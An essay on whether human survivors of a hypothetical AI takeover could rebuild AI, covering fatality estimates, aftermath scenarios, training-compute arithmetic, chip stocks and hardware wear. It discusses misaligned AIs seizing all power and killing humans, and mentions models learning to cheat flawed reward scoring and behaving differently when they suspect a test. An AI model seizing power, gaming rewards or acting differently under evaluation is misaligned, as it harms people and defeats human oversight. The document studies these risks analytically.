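# Whether Surviving Humans Could Rebuild AI After an AI Takeover

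## What survivors of an AI takeover might have left

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems seize effectively all power from humans. If some people survived, their ability to rebuild AI and use it to regain some say over the future would depend heavily on what they had left to build with. A takeover that killed almost nobody and left every power station running would put survivors in a very different position from one that left a few thousand people among ruins.

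### Takeover, permanence and counter-AI

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written in September 2025 by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a workable definition of takeover, in which misaligned AIs seize effectively all power. By misaligned, Greenblatt means that the AIs end up acting egregiously against their developers' intentions and that no other human group controls them. His definition excludes cases where people trade their power away and the AIs largely keep their side of the bargain, as well as a dictator who rules through obedient AI. It also excludes the gradual loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state described in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that this loss could also become effectively irreversible.

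A takeover is permanent if humans never regain a realistic way to contest AI rule. A counter-AI is an AI that survivors build or restart to contest or replace the ruling one. Restarting matters as much as building because a finished model is a file, and running it takes far fewer resources than creating it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a strict standard for calling a loss permanent and separates three outcomes that public debate tends to run together. Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Irreversible civilisational collapse means that people may live on but have lost for good the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation, which need not look like today's. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic means of regaining it, which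 could happen even to a large and prosperous population. The outcomes can overlap, but none implies another, and evidence that a takeover would destroy most factories does not show that nobody could rebuild them.

The same paper also argues that neither a failure to recover by some date, however late, nor a low estimate of the odds shows that recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims that the loss is permanent needs to explain why the routes to recovery would stay closed.

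Let *p* be the probability that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and let *Q* be the probability that humanity, given that catastrophe, avoids all three of extinction, collapse and disempowerment. The existential risk from such a catastrophe is then *p* × (1 − *Q*). Survivors' ability to rebuild AI can raise *Q* but does not change *p*. A bloodless takeover might not involve a catastrophe of that kind, so Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term for permanent losses that occur without one. They also warn against calculating *Q* by multiplying the separate chances of avoiding each outcome, because the three outcomes share causes.

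### The five ingredients of modern AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, says that an AI developer needs data, specialised labour and large-scale computing resources, and that assembling them for a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. For survivors, it makes sense to divide the computing resources into chips, electricity, and the weights and software that run on the chips, because a disaster could destroy one and spare another.

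Chips are the most expensive equipment survivors might have left. AI models run on accelerators, which perform the same kinds of calculation many times in parallel, and analysts count them in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of those were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. The stock has grown fast since then, as the new capacity that reaches buyers each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Since 2022, some 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025. According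 to its *AI data centers* database, 86 sites held an estimated 44% of the world's supply in September 2026. That share is uncertain; for the December version of the database, Epoch AI gives 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Survivors in most countries would therefore have very few accelerators within reach, and survivors in the United States would find a large part of theirs in a few dozen compounds.

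Electricity is cheap while a grid works but may be hard to get when it fails. The largest known AI site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds 1.475 million H100-equivalents, and its computing equipment draws 1,246 megawatts, Epoch AI reports. That is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, or roughly 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, about what a small electric heater uses. The accelerators sold by the time Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* would together draw more than 10 gigawatts, not counting the servers and buildings around them. A village generator could therefore run a few chips, but a training run on the scale of the leading laboratories needs a regional power system in good order.

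A trained model consists of weights, which are numbers that set the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons. Developers set most of them during pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, and then refine the model for particular uses. The finished weights are stored in a file, which some developers publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it as a safety problem that nobody can recall these open-weight models once they are released, but this could help survivors, because copies might remain. Other developers keep their weights on their own servers and offer access only over a network, so those models would be lost if those servers were. Survivors would also need the programs that load a model onto chips, and the extra code that lets it use tools, remember and carry out plans.

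Data matters mainly to survivors who must train a model from scratch. Pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet, after workers have removed duplicates and harmful material and put the rest into a usable format. A surviving model could replace some of this data through distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable students on as few as 1,000 examples. But those students had already been pre-trained, and distillation cannot produce the first teacher, so survivors with no models would need the raw text.

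Of everything needed to build AI, skilled people are the hardest to value from financial accounts. By cost, they come second to chips. Epoch AI found that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent about $180 million on compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai, also Chinese, spent $192 million on compute and $72 million on staff in half a year. Anthropic's 2025 figures, based on press reports, are $6.8 billion for compute and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. An older Epoch AI study of models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4 gave staff a larger share, 29–49% of development cost, and energy 2–6%. But staff spending only measures the cost of hiring people who exist, so it doesn't capture the loss of a specialist whom nobody can replace.

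Survivors who knew which ideas work, from memory or notes, could in principle skip much of the computing that AI companies use for research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of the runs that produced released models with total spending on research compute. The final runs took 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Most of the rest went on experiments, generating data and models that were never released. The evidence that prior knowledge reduces this other spending is thin. Companies behind the leaders can copy them, so final runs should take a larger share of their spending. MiniMax's share is larger, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and there are only three companies to compare.

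### How many people would be alive

All of this assumes that some people survive. Greenblatt guesses that, if an AI takeover happens, about 50% of the people alive at the time would die in expectation, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He calls the subject very speculative and his notes low-effort, but he shows how the numbers fit together, so readers can see where they might be wrong.

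The largest share of expected deaths comes from industrial expansion. AIs with all the power and no interest in people would kill everyone as a by-product of growth, by boiling the oceans or taking the biosphere apart for energy and materials. Greenblatt estimates that sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and sacrifice well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so a slight motive could be enough. The AI might care slightly about people, or other powerful parties, such as aliens it meets later, might compensate it for keeping them alive. He puts the chance of such a motive at about 85%. If it exists, he gives it a roughly 20% chance of failing to save people anyway, because the AI is impatient, is racing other AIs, or never acts on so small a priority. That leaves about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough to save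 people. He raises this slightly to account for AIs that care a good deal about people and AIs that do not want rapid growth, and arrives at a 25% chance that expansion kills a high fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Expected deaths from this cause are about 30%.

An AI's active motives for harming people add less to the risk. Because humans are so prominent in its training, an AI might develop specific preferences about them, and satisfying some of those preferences might mean killing people or altering them beyond recognition. Greenblatt estimates an 8% chance that this causes many deaths and a 4% chance that it causes extinction.

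An AI might also kill large numbers of people while seizing power, because this could make success more likely or help it keep what it has won, especially if it is only a little stronger than its opponents. Failed attempts by other AIs along the way could kill many as well. But an AI may want human allies for a transitional period. He guesses that if expansion does not cause extinction, the takeover kills 25% of people in expectation, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

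The extinction figures add up to 23% (15% + 4% + about 4%, since the 5% applies only to the remaining 85% of cases), which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, an average of 35% of people die from all causes combined, which adds about 26 points and brings the total close to 50%.

This estimate depends almost entirely on the 85% chance that an AI would care at least a little. One reader who replied to Redwood Research put the chance of an AI caring "even a little bit" at no more than 10–15%. Using that figure instead lowers the chance that a small motive exists and suffices from about 70% to around 10%, so few survivors would be expected.

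John Clark Levin, another writer on AI risk, disputes the estimate because he expects either few deaths or almost total ones. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would resist desperately, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also argues that defences tend to hold until they fail all at once, as when a pandemic overwhelms the hospitals and deaths jump, and that only a narrow range of events would kill about half of humanity. Similarly, most airliner accidents kill nobody, while roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone aboard. Levin adds that a rogue AI may be too erratic to consider how little it would lose by sparing people. He gives 29% to extinction or a tiny remnant in zoo-like captivity, 8% to a death toll between 1% and 99% of humanity, and 63% to a toll below 1%. Those figures are for superintelligence in general. If an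 AI does take over, he expects about 89% of people to die, which roughly matches his other figures if nearly all of the 63% are cases where no takeover happens.

The point about resistance is a good objection to Greenblatt's middle cases, at least those where people would see the danger coming. The airliner comparison is weaker, because passengers share one fuselage while people live on every continent. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, describes a project on whether an AI could kill everyone by nuclear war, disease or climate change. His team judged it very hard, though possible. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The project did not cover an industrial expansion that consumes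 the planet, which is Greenblatt's main cause of death, so it is evidence for survival only in the other cases. Levin's scale counts both 99.99% and 100% fatalities as near-total, although only the first would leave anyone to rebuild.

### Four aftermaths

We can also infer little from a death toll about what survivors would have to work with. Greenblatt notes that a weakly motivated AI might destroy the biosphere and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and keep them as software, which could take as little as a trillionth of its resources. He counts the sheltered people as survivors, but the scanned ones only if they consented or would accept it on reflection. Neither group would have anything to build with. For survivors outside such captivity, four situations cover most of the possibilities.

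(A) People and industry are intact under AI rule, either because the AI took over quickly or cleverly enough to need little killing, or because it still finds human labour and allies useful. In the terms of *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024), people are disenfranchised, meaning they have no influence over the course of civilisation. They are perhaps also dominated, if the AI uses illegitimate power to make them act as it wishes. They need not be incapacitated, which would mean losing the capacity to build flourishing lives of their own. Everything needed to build AI still exists, but people would need the ruling AI's permission to use it.

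(B) Industry is partly in ruins and most people are alive. A hard-fought takeover, or several failed attempts before one that succeeded, could end this way. Levin finds this outcome the least stable, since a large population with working factories is still a threat to its ruler. Survivors would lack some of what the remaining facilities need, such as power for a data centre or a supplier for a chip factory.

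(C) Industry is gone and few people survive. Vermeer's 800,000 survivors fit this case, scattered over the world with perhaps no chip engineer among them. The risk is now irreversible collapse as well as disempowerment, and recovery may take longer than any of the remaining machines would last.

(D) The ruling AI has itself failed, and nothing rules the ruins it left. One condition Vermeer's team set for extinction was that the AI could keep operating without human support; an AI that destroyed its human workforce too early might stop working. Survivors would then have no ruling AI to resist, and they would want to rebuild AI to help them recover. Physically, (D) could resemble (B) or (C), plus whatever the AI had built for itself. The remains could include the AI's own weights, which would be dangerous to restart.

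| Aftermath | Chips | Electricity | Weights and software | Data | Skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Intact, under AI rule | Plentiful, in the AI's hands | Working grid, in the AI's hands | Many copies, if the AI tolerates them | Intact | Alive, but skills fade without practice |
| (B) Partly ruined, most people alive | Many survive, few replacements | Patchy | Open-weight copies likely; closed models doubtful | Mostly intact, harder to reach | Most alive, teams broken up |
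| (C) Industry gone, few survivors | Scattered and ageing, no replacements | Small local generators | Chance finds on readable drives | Books and chance finds | Few or none |
| (D) Ruling AI has failed | As in (B) or (C), plus the AI's own | None until someone restarts it | As in (B) or (C), plus the AI's own | As in (B) or (C) | Fewer the longer the AI ruled |

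## How much computing power the rebuilt AI would need

The computing power survivors would need varies by many orders of magnitude, depending on how capable the rebuilt AI had to be. They could run an existing model, train a new one about as good as the models of 2025 or 2026, or try to match a ruling AI that has kept improving.

### Three possible targets

Running an existing model takes by far the least computing power. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter (another word for a weight). Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, so each token takes about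 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations. An H100, an accelerator that performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, could in principle process thousands of tokens a second. Memory is the tighter limit, because the chips have to hold all 671 billion parameters, which requires nine H100s at one byte per parameter. Smaller models need less memory, and according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the most capable models.

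Such a model would advise survivors on medicine, farming and repairs, and write programs for them. It could also do things that a ruling AI might object to, such as attacking software. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. But people would have to check the model's work. In Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

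Training a new model makes sense if no good weights survive, or if survivors distrust the ones that do. Weights from the same model family as the ruling AI might share its goals, and survivors might have no reliable way to tell. Training from scratch would give them control over the data and methods, but the developers of the AI that took over had that control too.

Survivors would need to match the ruling AI only if they meant to overpower it, so this target doesn't apply if that AI has already failed. The computing power required isn't fixed, because the ruling AI could keep adding more. Epoch AI reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Even if the ruling AI expanded no faster than that, its lead over survivors with a fixed stock of chips would grow by a factor of about 120 in five years, before counting any improvement in its software.

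### The arithmetic of training

A common rule of thumb for the computing that pre-training takes is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total number of operations (FLOP), N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Of the six operations, two go into predicting the next token and about four into working out how to adjust each parameter so that the next prediction is better. The time then follows from the hardware:

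time = C / (chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

A chip's utilisation is the share of its theoretical speed that it reaches in practice. It loses the rest while waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Suppose survivors have 1,000 accelerators, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and run them at 40% of that speed. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. A training run of 10²⁵ operations takes 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days, and a run of 10²⁶ takes about eight years.

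DeepSeek published enough detail about training DeepSeek-V3 to check this method. The model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take the 1,000 accelerators 95 days. DeepSeek's technical report gives 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China, or 116 days on 1,000 chips. The 40% assumption is therefore slightly optimistic even for a skilled team with good equipment. Survivors who gathered chips from many places would probably do worse, because chips have to exchange results constantly during training and slow connections would leave them idle.

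If a single data centre like Colossus 2 survived intact, its 1.475 million H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two days at the same utilisation.

### What frontier models take

Most companies keep the training compute of their best models secret, and some outside estimates have turned out to be too high. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic used about 10²⁷ operations to train Claude Mythos, its strongest model of spring 2026. The article adds that Epoch AI's long-run trend in training compute gives roughly the same number.

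On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people tend to overestimate how much computing power its models need. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure also covers reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

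The word "most" allows for the largest models to be exceptions. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov suggests that Claude Fable 5 may have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and that Anthropic's next, larger model will probably take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. For the smaller Claude Opus 4 models, he now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per active parameter, or 27 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that comes to 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which fits McCandlish's statement because Nesov lowered his earlier estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ to agree with it. He works backwards from prices and hardware, so all of these figures could be wrong by a factor of several.

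| Training run | Operations | Time on 1,000 accelerators | Time on 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 95 days | 1 day |
| Worked example | 10²⁵ | 290 days | 3 days |
| Claude Opus 4 models (Nesov's guess) | 7.3 × 10²⁵ | 6 years | 3 weeks |
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10²⁶ | 8 years | 4 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 (Nesov's guess) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 24 years | 3 months |
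| Anthropic's next large model (Nesov's guess) | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 120 years | 14 months |

With 1,000 accelerators, survivors could plausibly train something like the good open models of early 2025. A 2026 model would take them most of a decade, and the chips might not last that long. With 100,000 accelerators, about 0.5% of all those sold by the end of 2025, they could train nearly everything in the table.

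backslashN considers Anthropic's disclosure very bad news for proposed treaties that would restrain AI by monitoring large computing clusters, since dangerous models may not need such clusters. For survivors of a takeover the same fact is encouraging.

### Why the requirement keeps falling

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of overall AI progress to better algorithms, and the rest to larger training runs and more spending on data. 机器之心 reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. He adds that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

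The best measurements of falling AI costs are for running models. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. The decline is fastest, at 75-fold a year, when a model has just reached a score for the first time, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

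Survivors could not count on a 13-fold saving every year. Part of the decline in price may come from competition, since Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability. Another part presumably comes from better chips, which survivors could not buy. Most of the rest comes from the newer models themselves, so survivors who had o3 but not GPT-5.6 Luna would still need as much computing power as o3 requires.

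The most striking recent evidence on training is a chart of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. To calculate it, a tester gives the model a piece of text, takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next, and averages the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a study for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability OpenAI's newest model gave to the right token rose by about 2%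 a year before February 2026 and has risen by about 17% a year since.

Loss may have fallen faster because OpenAI used more computing power, not because training now needs less. Raschka says he would love to see the same chart plotted against training compute. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problems around March 2026, applied two years of ordinary research at once and began to use computing power that was already available. This explanation requires no sudden leap in methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also sees little change in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, followed by a huge jump. He notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

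Anthropic's figures are somewhat better evidence for improved methods. Its models' loss stayed at 0.279 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then fell to 0.250 by April 2026 and 0.237 with Claude Fable 5.2. If most of the models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, more computing power alone probably cannot explain the whole drop. But Anthropic has not said how many operations each model took, and the models with the lowest loss may be the ones that took more.

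### Inheriting the gains or rediscovering them

How much of this progress survivors would keep depends on where it is stored. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effect of better training text from that of better recipes for building and training models. They took one public recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations from different years, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, about seven hours of work for one accelerator, better data had cut the computing needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes had cut it 3.7-fold.

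This helps survivors, because the larger gain comes from text, which they can copy as files. Patel and Han also found that the two gains hardly depend on each other, so a group with the 2025 text and a 2019 recipe would keep most of the benefit of the text. The two factors multiply to about 44. If that held for larger runs, a group with neither would need 4.4 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that takes 10²⁵ with 2025 methods. On 1,000 accelerators, this would take 35 years instead of 290 days.

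Patel and Han give two reasons to doubt that their ratios hold for large models. A large model has room to learn from mediocre text, so careful selection of data may help it less. Better recipes may also have been valuable mainly because they made large runs possible, since older designs tend to become unstable or run out of memory as they grow. If survivors used old recipes, a large run might fail altogether.

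The newest methods would be harder for survivors to recover, because the leading companies have not published them. Nesov guesses that techniques which became available in 2026 reduce the computing needed by about a factor of three. Without them, the 290-day run would take about two years and five months. That is a serious delay, but losing the public text and recipes would cause a much longer one.

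Rediscovering how to build an AI takes more computing power than the final training run alone, because most ideas fail. In the companies that Denain and Wu studied, the training runs for released models used only about 10% to 23% of research compute. If survivors had to repeat the research in the same proportion, they would need between three and a half and eight years on their 1,000 accelerators to produce the model whose final run takes 290 days.

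Small experiments can recover some of the lost knowledge with little computing power. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024, people compete to train a model of 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as they can on eight H100s. By early 2025 they had cut the time from 45 minutes to about three. One of the best ideas, a new method of adjusting the weights called Muon, came with only the third record. According to a published summary, METR's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (April 2026) warns against reading too much into the contest, because its records leave out failed attempts and what works for a tiny model may not work for a large one.

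Training with little computing power also limits what a model can do. The models that Patel and Han trained answer simple multiple-choice questions and would be of little use to anyone rebuilding a country. DeepSeek-V3 better shows what a modest amount of computing power can achieve, but training it took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 300,000 times as many as Patel and Han's largest runs.

Survivors who wanted to improve a decent model could skip pre-training and rely on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pre-training loss, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than any of them and scores only 137. But reinforcement learning needs tasks with automatic scoring, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic maintains thousands of these. Errors in the scoring can also teach a model to cheat. In *Measuring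 model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discusses the limits of loss as a measure of progress and worries that a cap on pre-training alone would push companies towards smaller models with very intensive reinforcement learning.

Some early evidence suggests that saving computing power on pre-training would be a bad trade for survivors, because it might leave them with a less trustworthy counter-AI. Among four recent Claude models that went through the same later training, those with stronger pre-training misbehaved less in automated tests, with scores from 3.19 for the weakest down to 2.67 for the strongest. However, the strongest model was also the most likely to suspect a test, so it may have behaved better than it otherwise would.

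### The least that human-level AI might need

Nobody knows the smallest amount of computing that could produce an AI as capable as a person, and estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. Many are based on the brain. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimates the computing needed to run such an AI. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%. One H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 10²¹ would take about a million of them.

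The estimates differ most for training. In a 2020 draft report on forecasting AI, Ajeya Cotra compared several possible yardsticks for the computing it would take. One is the computing a human brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for about 10⁹ seconds, or roughly 30 years, this comes to 10²⁴ operations, which 1,000 accelerators could perform in a month. Another is the computing done by all nervous systems over the roughly billion years of evolution that led to humans. Cotra put this at about 10⁴¹ operations, which would take the same accelerators more than half a million times the age of the universe.

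The two figures are far apart because only the evolutionary one includes the computation it took to evolve a brain that learns certain things quickly from birth. Engineers should be able to do far better than evolution, which was a blind search that mostly selected for things other than intelligence, because they can study the result. Cotra's intermediate estimates assume a network that runs at about the brain's speed and learns by methods like those of 2020. These estimates rise with the time the AI must work on a task before it finds out whether it did well, since slower feedback means each lesson takes more computation. The requirement also depends on what "human-level" means, because an AI that can do most office work might need much less computation than one that can run a chip factory.

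The models of 2026 make the high estimates hard to believe. Developers trained them with roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ operations, at least 14 orders of magnitude below the evolutionary figure, and they already do well on PhD-level science questions. The lowest estimate has less support from these models, because they used more than 10²⁴ operations and still did not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. To learn as efficiently as a child, an AI would probably need methods nobody has found, and survivors would have to look for them with few chips to spare for experiments. Kaplan's limit of 10²⁶ operations may be a more useful guide. If companies reach human-level AI without exceeding it, 1,000 accelerators could repeat the final run in about eight years, provided someone still knew how.

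## Keeping the surviving chips running and powered

Survivors could get a counter-AI fastest by using existing accelerators. A tiny fraction of the world's supply would be enough for the smaller projects. It is less clear how long the chips would keep working and where the electricity would come from.

### How many chips exist and where they are

Two rough calculations put the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2026 between about 34 and 52 million H100-equivalents. The higher figure assumes one more year of 2.6-fold growth from the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. The lower figure is based on the 99 large sites in Epoch AI's database, which can supply 15.7 gigawatts to their computing equipment. The biggest sites get about one H100-equivalent from each kilowatt, so the 99 sites may hold nearly 16 million. If that is 46% of the world's supply, the total is about 34 million. Neither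 calculation subtracts scrapped chips, which Epoch AI ignores because the stock has grown so fast that old chips hardly affect it.

The table below assumes a total of 40 million.

| Location | H100-equivalents | How firm the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| 99 large data centres | 18 million | Could be 12 to 32 million |
| Smaller data centres, company and university clusters | Most of the other 22 million | A remainder, not a count |
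| Delivered but not yet running | Perhaps 8 million | Overlaps with the rows above; assumes installation takes three months |
| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 0.7 million | Could be 0.3 to 1.6 million; overlaps with the rows above |
| Graphics cards in home computers | Perhaps 10 million, on top of the 40 million | Depends on a guess about the average card |

There are many smaller clusters, and some are about the size of the 1,000-accelerator example used for training times. Delta, a research machine at the University of Illinois, has 1,168 GPUs (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*).

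Smuggled chips are the best-studied part of the undeclared stock. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Much of the trade is in small lots, and one dealer told reporters of orders for 200 or 300 chips at a time. The records may also have large gaps. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but when Nvidia counted the company's equipment, it found about 86,000. It is harder to know whether a hidden cluster could escape a ruling AI's notice.

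*Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* (Peddie) reports sales of 12.5 million PC graphics boards in one quarter and forecasts an installed base of 193 million by 2030. If the average board does a twentieth of an H100's work, which is a guess, those 193 million boards would equal almost 10 million H100s. Fortune (2025) describes a note from Yardeni Research, an investment research firm, about pooling idle chips in homes, offices, universities and crypto-mining servers. Such a network may be slower than a single cluster, but it can keep going when some of its computers fail.

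If an AI seized or destroyed only the 99 large sites, survivors would have about 22 million H100-equivalents left, or 8 million if those sites hold the top of Epoch AI's interval. An AI that controlled the big cloud companies' networks would probably get their smaller buildings too. Google alone owns roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). If survivors lost everything held by the five largest American owners, which is 71% of the total, they would still have about 12 million. Even 1% of the world's stock would be 400,000, or 400 times the example cluster.

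Scattered chips are much less useful for training than for running finished models. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Meta's network, a message between GPUs in different buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack. Those buildings are close together and share a network that Meta designed for the purpose. Survivors with chips in many towns could run a separate copy of a model in each town, but they would have to move the chips to one place to train a large model.

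### How chips and servers wear out

Electromigration is the classic way for a chip to wear out. The current in its finest wires slowly pushes metal atoms along, until a gap breaks the circuit or the displaced metal touches a neighbouring wire. James Black, an engineer at Motorola, published the standard formula in 1969:

MTTF = A × j⁻ⁿ × e^(Eₐ / kT)

MTTF is the mean time to failure, and A is a constant for a given kind of wire. The current density j is the current divided by the wire's cross-section, and n is usually between 1 and 2. Eₐ is the energy an atom needs to start moving, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. For copper wires, with Eₐ at 0.9 electronvolts, cooling a chip from 85°C to 65°C makes the expected life 5.6 times as long. Lowering the voltage and the clock speed by 10% each reduces the current by about 19%, which multiplies the life by another 1.5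 if n is 2.

Temperature changes also do damage. Silicon, solder and circuit board expand by different amounts, so each time a chip heats up or cools down, it strains the joints between them, which crack after enough cycles. Running a server all year therefore strains its solder less than shutting it down every night.

Memory tends to fail in small pieces. Recent Nvidia accelerators can replace a faulty row of memory with a spare one, but each bank has a limited number of spare rows.

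The rest of a server also wears out. Fans fail as their bearings wear, and manufacturers typically rate them for 50,000 to 70,000 hours, or six to eight years of continuous running. Power supplies contain capacitors that slowly dry out, faster in hot rooms. A competent electronics workshop can replace many of these parts, but it cannot repair the inside of an accelerator.

### What large clusters have recorded

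On a Meta cluster of about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions to training jobs per 1,000 servers a day, 78% of them caused by hardware. The GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused 22.9% of all interruptions, and devices on the servers' internal connections caused 18%. Faulty computing inside the GPUs caused 7.4%, network switches and cables 5.3%, and cooling only 0.3%. Survivors should expect cooling to cause a larger share, because they would lack Meta's maintenance staff and new fans.

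At that rate, 1,000 accelerators in 125 servers would stop about once every three and a half days. Older runs did about as badly or worse for their size. Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 A100s, the generation before the H100, and restarted the run more than 105 times, or once every 14 hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week in a run on 480 GPUs. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports one or two GPU failures a week on the 384 GPUs that trained the BLOOM model.

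Each stop delays a conventional training run because the chips work in sync and must all return to the last saved copy of the model. Larger clusters lose a greater share of their time this way. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, and a restart takes up to 10 minutes, so the cluster would do useful work only 44% of the time. Their new software raises this to 80% by letting the healthy part of the cluster continue. Survivors who took over a huge data centre without such software might get less than half of its potential output.

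Some faults don't stop the hardware from running. Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted numbers to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days. On Delta, one memory error went on for 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it. A small team without good diagnostic tools could train on damaged hardware for weeks and end up with a worthless model.

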